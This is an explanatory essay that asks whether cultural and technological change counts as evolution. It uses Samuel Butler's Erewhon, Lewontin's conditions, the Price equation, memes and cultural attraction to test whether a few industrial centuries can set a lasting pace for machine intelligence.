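# Whether cultural and technological change is evolution, and what a short industrial period can show about the pace of intelligence change

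## The argument that machines evolve, and the two questions it raises

Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another, and in the tools, customs and ideas that result. Scholars have compared it with the evolution of plants and animals since the nineteenth century, and they still disagree about how far the comparison holds. The disagreement bears on a forecast that writers have repeated since the 1860s, that machine intelligence will advance quickly because machines evolve much faster than living things. One of the earliest extended versions came from Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English satirist who farmed sheep in New Zealand for part of his twenties.

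### Butler's comparison

Butler read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) soon after he reached the colony. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines that reproduce, the American botanist Asa Gray was perhaps the first to publish a comparison of Darwin's theory with the history of tools. Gray wrote in 1860 that people add a new rig or rudder to an old boat, keep the best sorts for each use and let the others disappear. He said such improvements would spread as they do among cattle "if boats could engender".

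Butler went further in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published under the pseudonym Cellarius in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. He traced all machinery back to the lever, compared the lever with the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and found "gigantic strides" where animals and plants had made slow progress, but he gave no figures in years. In his account, usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He added in a footnote that human selection is "more prompt" than natural selection, though less sure, which is the closest the letter comes to explaining the difference in pace.

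Butler enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865 and then rewrote it for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as he recalled in the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901. The novel's narrator visits a country that long ago destroyed most of its machines, and he translates the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. Butler attributes the treatise to a "professor of hypothetics" whose case the narrator calls "reasoning, or unreasoning".

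The comparison in years appears in *The Book of the Machines*, the first of the three chapters that reproduce the treatise. The professor assumes "for the sake of argument" that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and compares this with the progress machines have made in the last thousand. He then supposes that the world may last another twenty million years, and asks what machines will have become by then.

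The record in this argument is one twenty-thousandth as long as the period to which the professor applies it. This is like watching a runner for about four seconds and predicting where he will be a day later. The professor also gives no measure of progress, so a reader cannot check how much faster the machines have advanced. Their average pace also depends on the starting date. If the family of machines begins with the lever, as Butler had it in 1863, its history is many times longer than a thousand years, and the average pace is lower because machines changed little for much of that time.

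The professor places the danger far in the future. In the next chapter, *The Machines*, he insists that the human body never advanced "with anything like the rapidity" of machines, and he finds this the most alarming feature of the case. Yet he wonders what engines will be like in twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years. In the concluding part of *The Machines*, he reports the view of people who would accept rule by machines, and they expect the change in ten thousand years or ten times that. Machines could therefore improve much faster than animals and still take many thousands of years to become dangerous. Predicting large gains within decades requires an absolute rate of improvement, which a comparison with animals cannot provide.

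Butler also anticipated the objection that machines do not reproduce. The professor replies that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system, and people may serve machines as the bee serves clover. He adds that a steam engine is more like a city than a single animal, since separate specialised machines make each of its parts. The reply is better than it looks, because reproduction with outside help is common in nature. But the analogy overlooks that engineers usually mean to change an engine when they build a new one, while a bee carries pollen without redesigning the flower.

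Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, closed part of that gap in a talk of about 1867, which *Babbage Meets Darwin* also describes. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself, with slight accidental differences. The machines best at supplying themselves with fuel would stay active longest, so natural selection would operate without anyone choosing among them. No engine of Marshall's day worked this way, and his example shows how much Butler's machines still depended on people.

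A second philosopher in *Erewhon* rejects the treatise and describes machines as "extra-corporeal limbs". A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own together. On this view, machines are extensions of people, not a separate race that could outrun them. The professor was alarmed by how fast human beings are extending themselves, and a forecast about machines is a forecast about people and their equipment.

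### What Butler meant by it

Butler denied believing the professor's theory. In a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called it "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He wrote that he put it in the novel to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended religion by analogy with nature. He repeated the denial in the *Preface to Second Edition*, dated 9 June 1872, and hinted at the same target with the phrase "specious misuse of analogy".

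Some readers have drawn other conclusions. In a mailing-list message, *Erewhon by Samuel Butler, ~1870*, Robin Hanson (2001) judged that Butler approved of machines taking over and used the fictional country to make his views harder to detect. Hanson is an economist who has modelled economic history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own steady rate. Commentators also disagree about whether Butler meant to support or criticise Darwin's theory. In *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, Barry Allen (2023) calls him "a satirist captured by a serious thought", referring to his four later books on evolution and heredity. In those books Butler argued that need and effort direct the variations on which selection acts, whereas Darwin had relied mainly on chance.

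The letter to Darwin is the most direct evidence of what Butler thought in 1872, although he admired Darwin and had reason to reassure him after reviewers said the novel mocked Darwin's work. Butler's sincerity does not determine whether the reasoning is sound. His own diagnosis is more useful, because he identified the use of analogy as the weak point, and later critics of machine evolution have made the same objection.

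### Terms and dates

Biological evolution is change in the inherited characteristics of a population over generations. One cause is natural selection, in which some variants leave more descendants than others and become more common because descendants resemble their parents. Mutation supplies new variants, and chance and migration also change how common each variant is. Over long periods, these processes produce new species.

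Students of cultural evolution define culture as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from others by teaching, imitation or other social learning. Languages and methods of casting iron are both examples. Technology is the tools, machines and techniques that people use for practical ends. It overlaps with culture because people learn from one another how to build physical objects such as engines. The industrial period is the roughly 250 years since mechanised production began to spread from Britain.

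These 250 years are a small part of the history of technology. The dates below are approximate, and archaeologists still revise the older ones.

| Starting point | Years ago | Industrial period as a share of the time since |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 0.008% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.08% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 2% |
| Mechanised industry | 250 | 100% |

The phrase "cultural evolution" covers two kinds of theory, and a forecaster could draw different conclusions from each. Nineteenth-century stage theories, such as those of Herbert Spencer and the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan, held that all societies advance through the same stages, often from savagery through barbarism to civilisation. These theorists treated living peoples with simple tools as survivors from the lower stages, and imperial governments used such rankings to justify colonial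 rule. Most anthropologists have since abandoned the idea that societies follow a common sequence.

Modern theories of cultural change start from a population of people who learn from one another. Researchers ask who copies whom, how accurately they copy, and which practices spread or die out. These theories don't assume that change leads to a fixed destination, and a population can lose skills as well as gain them. Critics of cultural evolution often attack the idea that cultures climb a ladder of progress, while supporters defend the population models, so the two sides can argue without addressing each other's claims.

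The difference matters considerably for a forecast about machines. Population models don't assume a direction or a next stage, as the ladder view does, and anyone who wants a rate of change from them must measure it. Butler's professor draws on both traditions. He explains the improvement of machines by selection, but he also writes of "higher machines" and their advance as if the direction were already settled.

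### The argument in four premises

Without the satire, the case for rapid progress in machine intelligence rests on four premises:

1. Continuity: technological change continues biological evolution in new materials.
2. Pace: in recent centuries technology has changed far faster than animals and plants.
3. Record: those centuries are long enough to establish a pace that will persist.
4. Membership: machine intelligence belongs to the same process of technological change and shares its pace.

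Later writers have kept this structure but shortened the timetable. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected growing computer power over the next half-century to take robots past a reptile stage, after which they would learn like mammals, model their world like primates and eventually reason like humans. He took the order of the stages from the history of animals but based the timetable on the much shorter history of computers. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has gone further, arguing that a single law of acceleration governs both life and technology.

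Even if that continuity is true, it doesn't support a forecast, because evolution has no standard speed. Some bacteria can divide every twenty minutes in good conditions, while elephants take decades to replace a generation. Both evolve by natural selection, but no biologist would use a century of change in bacteria to estimate a century of change in elephants. Butler's professor expects a similar difference within a single machine, with the piston and cylinder staying as they are for "myriads of years" while the rest of the engine changes a great deal.

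The pace of change therefore has to be estimated from observation, and observations of industrial machinery cover only a few centuries. Those centuries might be typical of what follows, or they might be a burst that depended on cheap coal, growing populations or the spread of schooling, and that slows when such causes weaken. If they were a burst, the forecast fails even if machines evolve in the full sense of the word, so the argument also needs the premise about the record.

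Even if continuity is false and machines evolve only figuratively, a forecaster could still measure how quickly engines or computers have improved and project the trend. Engineers do this without holding any view about natural selection. The projection's reliability would depend on the quality of the record and on the forecaster's reasons for expecting the causes of past improvement to continue. Critics who show that technology does not evolve therefore do not refute this version of the forecast.

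Continuity between two processes matters only when someone uses it to infer the rate of one from the rate of the other, whether from animals to machines or from machinery in general to machine intelligence. Calling both processes evolution does not justify that inference. Similar causes would need to govern their speed, such as the supply of new variants, the accuracy of copying, the time between generations and the strictness of selection. Butler's footnote about the promptness of human selection counts against him here. If people select machines by a quicker method than nature uses on animals, machines may well change faster, but the history of animals becomes a poor guide to how much faster or for how long.

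The membership premise involves the same kind of transfer. Clocks developed into watches over several centuries. This history is stronger evidence about the making of small mechanisms than about the growth of machine reasoning, which may depend on different resources and meet different obstacles.

The argument raises two questions. The first is whether the causes that set the speed of cultural and technological change are similar enough to those that set the speed of biological evolution for the pace of one to inform an estimate of the other. The second is whether 250 years of industry, about a fiftieth of the time since farming began, can establish a lasting pace.

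## What a process needs in order to count as evolution

Researchers use the word "evolution" for several kinds of change, and machines resemble animals much more closely under some definitions than under others. The loosest definition covers almost any change in what a population does, while the strictest requires something that copies itself as faithfully as a gene. The choice matters for a forecast because showing that technological change fits a definition shows only that it shares the causes specified in that definition, and loose definitions specify very few. Specialists have not agreed on a definition. Nichols, Scott-Phillips and colleagues write that research on cultural evolution has grown rapidly and outpaced its theory.

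### Four definitions, from loose to strict

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) sets out four nested definitions, adapted from a diagram by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The broadest is the populational frame, in which an observer treats culture as a population of separate items, such as utterances, meals or tools, sorts them into types, and tracks how common each type is over time. Almost any change meets this definition, including daily changes in the share of a city's people who carry umbrellas.

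Under the next framework, a population is evolutionary when the earlier frequencies of its types largely explain the later ones. Umbrella use doesn't qualify, because today's weather explains the number of umbrellas in use today much better than yesterday's number does. Regional accents do qualify, because children learn to speak from the people around them, so the accents of one generation largely explain those of the next.

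The selectional frame adds reproduction. Items give rise to further items that resemble them, and some types leave more descendants than others. The innermost frame, the replicator frame, requires that resemblance to come from faithful copying, like the copying of genes. Claidière and colleagues count all four frames as Darwinian in some sense, though writers who call a process Darwinian often mean the selectional one.

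The usual statement of what selection needs comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes as perhaps the most commonly cited summary:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
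3. Parents' contributions to future generations correlate with those of their offspring.

The principles do not specify how traits are inherited. Lewontin wrote that the correlation between parents and offspring could come from Mendelian genes, from material in the cell outside the nucleus, or from culture. The principles do not require scarcity either. If one of two bacterial strains divides faster than the other, selection occurs even when both have more broth than they can use.

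In one of his examples, Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it and the building blocks for new copies. Copying errors produced new variants, and the variants that copied fastest took over. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, selection strongly favored a resistant variant, which doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so selection favored neither.

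Lewontin's remark about culture can be read in two ways. In the first, people are the population and culture is one of the ways they inherit traits. For example, a potter's children may learn her craft, prosper from it and raise larger families. In the second, the pots are the population, and each pot descends from earlier pots that its maker had seen. A forecast about machines requires the second reading, in which objects have descendants. Lewontin allowed that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, but he also said that biologists had little direct evidence of selection on units other than the individual organism.

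Darwin had already applied selection to cultural items themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) recounts that he endorsed the philologist Max Müller's view that words and grammatical forms struggle for life in every language, with the shorter and easier forms constantly prevailing. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin added that the survival of "certain favoured words" in this struggle is natural selection, and he meant this literally. This process fits Lewontin's principles well enough if an utterance counts as the offspring of the utterances from which the speaker learned the word.

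### Selection and biased copying in one equation

Whether selection operates at all is a separate matter from how much of a change it accounts for. The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides any change in the average of a trait into two parts, and El Mouden, Nettle and two colleagues applied it to culture in 2014. For toolmakers who train apprentices, it reads:

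Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the width of the points a maker produces, and Δz̄ is the change in average width from makers to apprentices. Each maker trains w apprentices, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when makers of wider points train more people. Δz is the average difference in point width between a maker's apprentices and the maker, and E means the average over all makers. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes that arise in transmission.

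Suppose half the makers in a valley produce points 20 mm wide and train one apprentice each, while the other half produce points 24 mm wide and train three each.

| | 20 mm makers | 24 mm makers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentices per maker | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apprentices' points, if they copy exactly | 20 mm | 24 mm | 23 mm |
| Apprentices' points, if each trims 0.5 mm | 19.5 mm | 23.5 mm | 22.5 mm |

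The makers' average is 22 mm. The covariance is the average of w × z, (20 + 72) / 2 = 46, minus the product of the averages, 2 × 22 = 44, which leaves 2. Dividing the covariance by the average of two apprentices per maker gives a selection term of 1 mm, so exact copying would raise the mean to 23 mm. If every apprentice trims 0.5 mm, the transmission term is −0.5 mm and the mean ends at 22.5 mm.

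Very different histories can produce the same total change. If every maker trained two apprentices and every apprentice made points half a millimetre wider than the master's, the mean would also go from 22 to 22.5 mm, with no selection. Anthropologists call such changes guided variation when learners make them on purpose or after trials. An archaeologist with only the two averages could not tell these valleys apart. That would take evidence of who learned from whom, which rarely survives in the ground.

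The equation also does not explain the change it divides up. It follows from the definitions of average and covariance, so it holds for any population in which someone can assign descendants to ancestors. The makers of wide points might train more apprentices because their points kill more deer, because they live beside the best flint, or because a chief sends his dependants to them. The covariance between width and teaching would be the same in each case, so finding the reason requires other evidence.

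The example also shows that a selection term measured once is a poor guide to later change. If the same rules continue, with one apprentice for each maker in the narrow line, three for each in the wide line, and half a millimetre trimmed each generation, the mean rises from 22 mm to 22.5 and then 22.6, before falling to about 22.4. Selection adds 1 mm in the first generation, 0.6 in the second and about 0.26 in the third, because makers in the narrow line become rare and less variation remains. The trimming stays at 0.5 mm, so by the third generation it exceeds the effect of selection. Extending the first generation's trend would have predicted 23.5 mm after three generations.

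### Memes and the demand for exact copies

The best-known attempt to meet the strictest definition is the theory of memes, which the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976. A replicator is an entity that makes faithful copies of itself, and Dawkins suggested that tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots are replicators that pass from mind to mind. Such an account usually also needs an "interactor". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher David Hull introduced this word for the thing that interacts as a whole with its environment and so causes some replicators to multiply more than others. In animals, genes are the replicators and bodies are commonly the interactors.

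Culture divides less neatly, because a mistake in a potter's plan, in her hand movements or in the finished pot can reappear in another potter's work, depending on what that potter attends to. The philosopher William Wimsatt made this point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it with two others. The first is that people often copy poorly. A guest who enjoys a sponge cake and tries to bake one will probably arrive at a different recipe or use one he already knew. The second is that the sources of an idea are often hard to identify, since a person may come to believe in God through one preacher, two parents or a whole village of believers. Mendel's laws depend on discrete genes from identifiable parents, but the number of sources from which people take an idea is not so regular.

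Ideas also depend on one another, which makes it hard to say where one meme stops. Nobody can acquire a belief in relativity, for example, without many other beliefs about physics. Defenders reply that the parallel with genes still holds, because a gene's effects also depend on other genes and on its surroundings, and biologists have to study it in that context. This reply addresses the worry about context better than the worry about copying.

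The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends memes by loosening the definition. He treats them as "ways" of doing or making something, and requires only that later instances resemble earlier ones closely enough for selection to act. This keeps the term "meme" but moves memes from the replicator frame into the selectional one. Another defence is that only some cultural traits are true replicators. A memorised prayer plausibly is one, but this leaves open how much of culture is like that.

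Selection can work without replicators. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd showed in a 1998 model that a population can preserve a practice even when each learner copies badly. Learners in the model tend to adopt the most common variant. Their errors differ, and this tendency corrects many of them, so the next generation has nearly the same mixture of variants as the last. Inheritance therefore occurs at the level of the population, even if individual pupils don't closely resemble their teachers. If selection is weak, poor copying still loses useful variants that accurate copying would have kept. Boyd and Henrich believe that selection in culture is strong enough to make up for this, but that has to be tested on particular traits.

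### The case against cultural evolution

In "Does Culture Evolve?" (1999), Lewontin and the historian Joseph Fracchia rejected the idea that culture evolves, on several grounds. This does not contradict Lewontin's 1970 paper, which set out the conditions for selection but left open whether cultural items meet those conditions.

Fracchia and Lewontin first denied that culture has clear units. If monotheism is a unit, it must be possible to count its copies in a population, and they saw no way to do this. Riskin (2018), in *The Value of W, or, Interdisciplinary Engagements on Culture*, describes the answer of Marcus Feldman, a biologist who helped to found the mathematical study of culture in the 1970s. Feldman defended "observable units of culture", by which he meant behaviours or customs that follow statistical rules of transmission. He did not include grand ideas such as monotheism.

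Riskin, a historian of science, remains doubtful. She likens a model of independent cultural traits to a Cubist portrait, which is legitimate as a representation but misleading if taken as proof. Feldman has said that models show what is possible, which is a weaker claim than the one she fears. The objection about units is therefore strong against a theory of religions or political systems, but much weaker against a study of pronunciations or point widths. A forecast that treats "intelligence" or "technology" as a single evolving unit is more like a theory of monotheism than a study of point widths.

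They also denied that culture has any counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection. The sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* (2005) that biological and cultural evolution both depend on heritable variation and competitive selection of information, although genes and imitation transmit it by different mechanisms. In his view, the transfer of information is as literal in culture as in biology. The 1970 principles support Runciman here, because they don't specify a mechanism. But his reply doesn't show that a given trait spreads by selection. As the valley with equal numbers of apprentices illustrates, a trait can change in a consistent direction without selection.

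Their next objection, in words that Riskin quotes, was that "no one transhistorical law or generality" can explain the dynamics of all historical change. Runciman claimed no such law, and argued that neither species nor cultures develop according to laws that would let anyone predict their future. This succeeds as a defence of cultural evolution, because evolutionary biology does not rely on such laws either.

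Finally, Fracchia and Lewontin objected that evolutionary schemes leave out social power and each society's particular history, which they considered central to any explanation of cultural change. Runciman held, correctly, that general and particular explanations are compatible, as they are in the study of species. But conquest did much to spread Spanish in Mexico, and a record of the rising frequency of Spanish words would show the spread while leaving out the conquest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt. If selection among cultural traits depends on what people recognise, keep and pass on, and if history shapes those dispositions, then explaining change by selection may add little to what historians already do. This objection is the hardest to answer in general terms. Answering it requires cases in which counting variants reveals something that historians had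 missed.

### Cultural attraction

Other critics accept that culture evolves but doubt that selection is the main cause of cultural change. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has argued since the 1990s that people usually infer what was meant and rebuild it, rather than copy what they see or hear. Because human minds and circumstances are alike in many ways, people tend to rebuild it in similar forms. Sperber calls the forms on which these changes converge attractors, whether or not anyone finds them appealing.

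Claidière and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes corrects the mistake without thinking, so the proper spelling survives because the copying was inaccurate. Colour words work similarly. A child who learns "red" from poor samples still tends to settle on the shade that human colour vision makes most salient, which keeps the meaning steady from one speaker to the next. Colour vision does less to fix the meanings of "crimson" and "indigo", and people's ideas of them vary more.

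A model of two pronunciations of "data" illustrates how attraction differs from selection. One sounds roughly like "dar-ta", after the Latin, and the other like "day-ta", which suits the English sound system better. Each number in the table is how many utterances of a given kind one current utterance leads to at the next step.

| | Further "dar-ta" | Further "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
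| Each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Each utterance of "dar-ta" or "day-ta" leads to 5 more of the same form. "Day-ta" still rises from one utterance in a thousand to a stable 86%, because many people who hear "dar-ta" go on to say "day-ta" and few do the reverse. Each "dar-ta" leads to more utterances in total than each "day-ta", 9 against 5.1, but almost half of those 9 are "day-ta", so the total number of descendants doesn't show which form will become more common.

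If the two numbers off the diagonal were close to zero, each form would produce only its own kind, and the model would describe ordinary selection. Claidière and colleagues therefore treat selection as a special case of attraction. They present the table as a sketch and grant that "attraction" describes a pattern without explaining it. The explanation is whatever pulls the changes one way, such as the sound system of English or the structure of the human eye. Some critics have found the approach empty for this reason, but this criticism fails when researchers can identify the pull independently of its result.

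In the "data" model with these numbers, "day-ta" passes 44% after one step and 61% after two, then climbs slowly and stops, even though the causes stay the same throughout. Early speed in such a process reflects the distance to the attractor, and an observer who saw only the first two steps could not tell where the rise would end.

### Evolution without natural selection

Liane Gabora, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, goes further than Sperber and removes selection from the account of culture. In *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework*, Gabora (2018) defines an evolutionary process as one that shows cumulative, adaptive and open-ended change, and a Darwinian process as one that works through natural or artificial selection. Her definition of evolution does not fit the nested scheme, because it requires cumulative improvement but not selection,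 and none of the four frames does that.

Her argument, developed with the mathematician Mike Steel, starts from heredity. Living things carry a self-assembly code. Cells interpret this code to build a body, and reproduction copies it without interpretation. Germ cells are protected from changes to the rest of the body, so a blacksmith doesn't pass on his strong arms to his children. Gabora and Steel (2021), in *An evolutionary process without variation and selection*, treat natural selection as the answer to the puzzle of how organisms accumulate adaptations when each generation loses what the last one acquired. This puzzle doesn't arise in culture, because an apprentice can learn the blacksmith's improved hammer stroke directly.

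*An evolutionary process without variation and selection* argues that language is not the cultural equivalent of such a code. Language encodes many things, but not instructions for making more languages, and speakers pass on changes that they acquired during their lives. Gabora adds in *How Does Culture Evolve?* (2024) that thought produces variation non-randomly, contrary to an assumption she finds in Darwin's theory. She proposes that culture evolves not by selection but by people reorganising their own ideas and exchanging the results, much as she believes the earliest life did before it had a genetic code. She considers this process less efficient than natural selection, though still adaptive. She restated the case for general readers in *Psychology Today*, and The Common Sense's *Culture Doesn’t Self Optimise, It Needs Conscious Direction* (2025) reports her conclusion that cultural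 progress depends on deliberate choices.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "natural selection". Lewontin's principles require neither random variation nor the loss of acquired traits, and Darwin himself thought that organisms could inherit some acquired traits. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes is a difficult case for Gabora. An enzyme copied the RNA, which was not used as instructions for building a body, yet Lewontin considered it a clear instance of selection. She could reply that the folded molecule serves as a body, but that would make her criterion much easier to satisfy.

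The rest of the dispute is about how much change comes from selection and how much from transmission. The changes Gabora has in mind belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. If apprentices in the valley altered their masters' points by 5 mm in a generation, the 1 mm due to selection would hardly matter, and she would be right about that valley whatever anyone called the process. The speed of change would then depend on how quickly people have and share ideas, and the lifespans and birth rates that limit evolution in animals would be almost useless for predicting it.

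### A word, a recipe and a stone tool

The definitions give different verdicts on ordinary examples, and for some examples the verdict depends on facts about how people learned.

| Definition | The word "data" | A recipe for dal | A stone point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populational | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evolutionary | Yes, since speakers learn from speakers | Yes, if cooks learn from earlier dishes | Yes, if makers learn from earlier points |
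| Selectional | In part; conversion does more in the model | Only if some versions leave more descendants | Yes in the valley with unequal teaching |
| Replicator | Nearly, for the sound; no for the meaning | Only for a written text | No |
| Gabora's evolution | Doubtful, since nothing accumulates | Possibly, over a long tradition | Yes, for a tradition that keeps improving |

The sound of a word fits the replicator test better than its meaning does. Claidière and colleagues accept, as a fair simplification, that children imitate the sound of "dog". Children cannot imitate its meaning, because they cannot hear it. A child who hears someone admire a terrier has to work out that the word covers all dogs and no cats. Darwin's claim about favoured words therefore applies best to their sounds, where short and easy forms can outnumber long ones.

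A recipe is less like a gene, because cooks reconstruct dishes rather than copy them exactly. An experienced cook changes a new recipe to suit his taste the first time he makes it, and someone who knows Indian cooking can reproduce a dal after one mouthful because he already knows the usual ingredients and methods. Even when cooks use identical copies of a cookbook, each makes his own version of the dish. Recipes also differ in how long people keep using them once learned. Home cooks try many dishes but go on making only a few. This "stickiness", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from a 2009 model by Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson, can make a dish common even if it hasn't been passed to more people than its rivals.

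Stone points come closest to the selectional definition, since a hunter may well prefer one design because it performs better. But where a task has only a few workable solutions and makers can find them easily, people who never learned from one another will repeatedly arrive at the same design. In that case, similar points across a continent are not evidence of descent. Testing for evolution requires evidence that makers learned from one another, such as a shared feature that doesn't affect how the point works.

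The three examples change for different reasons. The sound of a word drifts towards what is easy to say, a recipe towards what cooks like and know, and a projectile point towards what works on the hunt. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, regards this variety as the real obstacle to a unified Darwinian theory of culture, because some cultural cases resemble genetic evolution more closely than others. This variety is equally an obstacle to using the pace of change in one kind of cultural item to estimate the pace in another.

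## Whether invention and intellectual progress fit the definition

Words and recipes mostly change without anyone planning the result. Engines, computer programs and scientific theories are harder to fit into an evolutionary account, because the people who change them foresee some of the consequences. An engineer who wants a longer bridge, for example, can reject many designs without building them. Butler's comparison of machines with animals fails if this foresight means that invention isn't evolution. If foresight only makes evolution faster, the comparison holds, but we still need to find out how much faster.

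Invention also differs from genetic evolution in animals because people learn from people other than their parents and combine parts from largely unrelated traditions.

### Directed change and the "Lamarckian" label

Mutations have physical causes, but they are blind in the sense that an animal's need for a trait doesn't make the right mutation more likely. *The Cultural Evolution of Technology and Science* (Mesoudi, Laland and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with cultural innovation, which people can partly direct. This is called guided variation, and *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) adds that the variants it produces succeed more often, on average, than chance variants would.

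Some innovation is unguided. Toolmakers typically cannot see a difference in shape of less than about 3%, so a maker who intends an exact copy may produce a slightly larger or smaller one, and these errors add up over generations. Mesoudi and colleagues report that the sizes of Clovis points, which hunters made in North America near the end of the last ice age, fit a model in which such errors are the only source of change. Other artefacts don't fit this model, which suggests that their makers favoured some forms over others.

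Writers often call cultural change "Lamarckian", after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on traits they acquire through use and effort. The label fits if people inherit the traits, as when an apprentice learns the smith's improved stroke, but it fits less well if techniques have the descendants, because the improved stroke is then a new variant. Selection can operate in both cases, since Lewontin's principles allow for acquired traits.

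Some critics would still reserve "Darwinian" for change caused mostly by selection. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, answers that selection and directed change can operate together. He also argues against the strictest form of the criticism. When the trait in the Price equation is reproductive success itself, the selection term is a variance, which is never negative. If the equation's second term were always zero, the average fitness of animals could never fall. Average fitness does sometimes fall, so the second term, which also absorbs changes in the environment, is not always zero in genetic evolution. A rule that excluded culture because its second term is not zero would therefore exclude animals too.

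Directed change alters what sets the pace. Mesoudi simulated a population in which each member has a trait value between 0 and 100, starting at about 10. In the selection version, new members sometimes copy the member with the highest value. In the directed version, they copy someone at random and then tend to adjust the value upwards. The population gets close to 100 in both versions. But selection works faster in a larger population, because there are more variants to choose from, while population size doesn't affect the speed of directed adjustment. A forecaster who expects more inventors to bring faster progress is therefore assuming that good ideas are rare and spread by copying.

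The shape of the curve is an unreliable way to tell selection from directed adjustment. In the simulation, the curve for selection rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off, while the curve for directed adjustment climbs steadily until it nears the limit. But other researchers have shown that directed adjustment can also produce an S-shaped curve if some people adjust more strongly than others.

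### Learning from people who are not parents

Animals inherit genes from their parents, but a person can learn a technique from anyone willing to show it. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich imagine a man whose uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait fastening the sinew. The nephew copies all three features, although only the plait makes the bow shoot farther. As long as bows with that plait tend to shoot farther, it will spread even if nobody knows why it works.

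People can pass techniques to others who are not their children, but this doesn't stop technological change from counting as evolution. Bacteria pass genes to cells that are not their offspring, and biologists still study their evolution. A technique can pass from person to person many times in one lifetime, while a gene in a species like ours spreads only as fast as its carriers have children. The gene that lets northern Europeans digest milk as adults took around 5,000 years to become fairly common.

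Countries can also benefit from knowledge developed elsewhere. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues that this is why the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead. China could grow at about 8% a year, against about 3% in Australia, by importing what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees could not catch up with early humans this way, because genetic changes in one line could not reach the other. Cultural and genetic change can therefore both accumulate improvements but produce very different gaps between leaders and followers.

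People copy techniques that appear to work, but they often misjudge which ones do. Singh and colleagues argue that magical practices spread because they seem to produce the desired result. Baseball scouts made a similar but more ordinary mistake when they chose players for traits that were easy to see and undervalued others, which led to badly designed teams. A practice can become common quickly and still be useless, so the speed of its spread is a poor measure of improvement.

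### Technology as recombination

Medieval shipwrights in the Baltic probably made the first rudders that hung from the stern by combining a fixed rudder from Norse trading ships with a new kind of iron hinge. According to Boyd and colleagues, the hinge came from the large doors of castles and cathedrals rather than from earlier ships. Animals can rarely borrow from other lineages in this way. For example, a bat cannot acquire a useful gene from a bird.

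The economist W. Brian Arthur made such borrowing central to his theory in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). In his account, every technology combines parts that are themselves technologies, and each new device can become a part of later ones. Arthur accepts that technology evolves, but he doubts that small changes to existing designs explain the most novel devices. One of his main examples is the jet engine. Nobody could have developed it by gradually altering a piston engine, but its designers already had compressors and turbines.

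Biology has a few comparable events. The ancestors of plant and animal cells took in bacteria whose descendants now supply the cells with energy, and some plant species arose from crosses between two other species. Recombination across distant lineages is rare in nature, but it doesn't violate the definition of evolution. It does make the history harder to trace. If a rudder has a door among its ancestors, its ancestry is a network, and an analyst must decide how much of the rudder descends from each source before applying the Price equation.

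Recombination could make technology accelerate, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. But most pairs are useless, and someone has to find the useful ones. Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested a version of the idea in 2006 with a program that joined simple logic circuits at random and kept any combination that met a need on a preset list. It produced complicated circuits, but only after simpler useful ones had provided the parts. The pace depended on which intermediate devices were worth keeping, so it could not be worked out from the number of possible combinations.

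### Whether guesses are blind

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that even deliberate discovery is a form of selection. In a 1960 paper, he argued that all real gains in knowledge come from blind variation and selective retention. People produce trial ideas, test them against some standard and keep those that pass. Variation is blind in his sense when people produce it without knowing which trials will succeed, so it need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the whole horizon follows a fixed pattern, but its search is blind because the sweep isn't guided by where the ships are.

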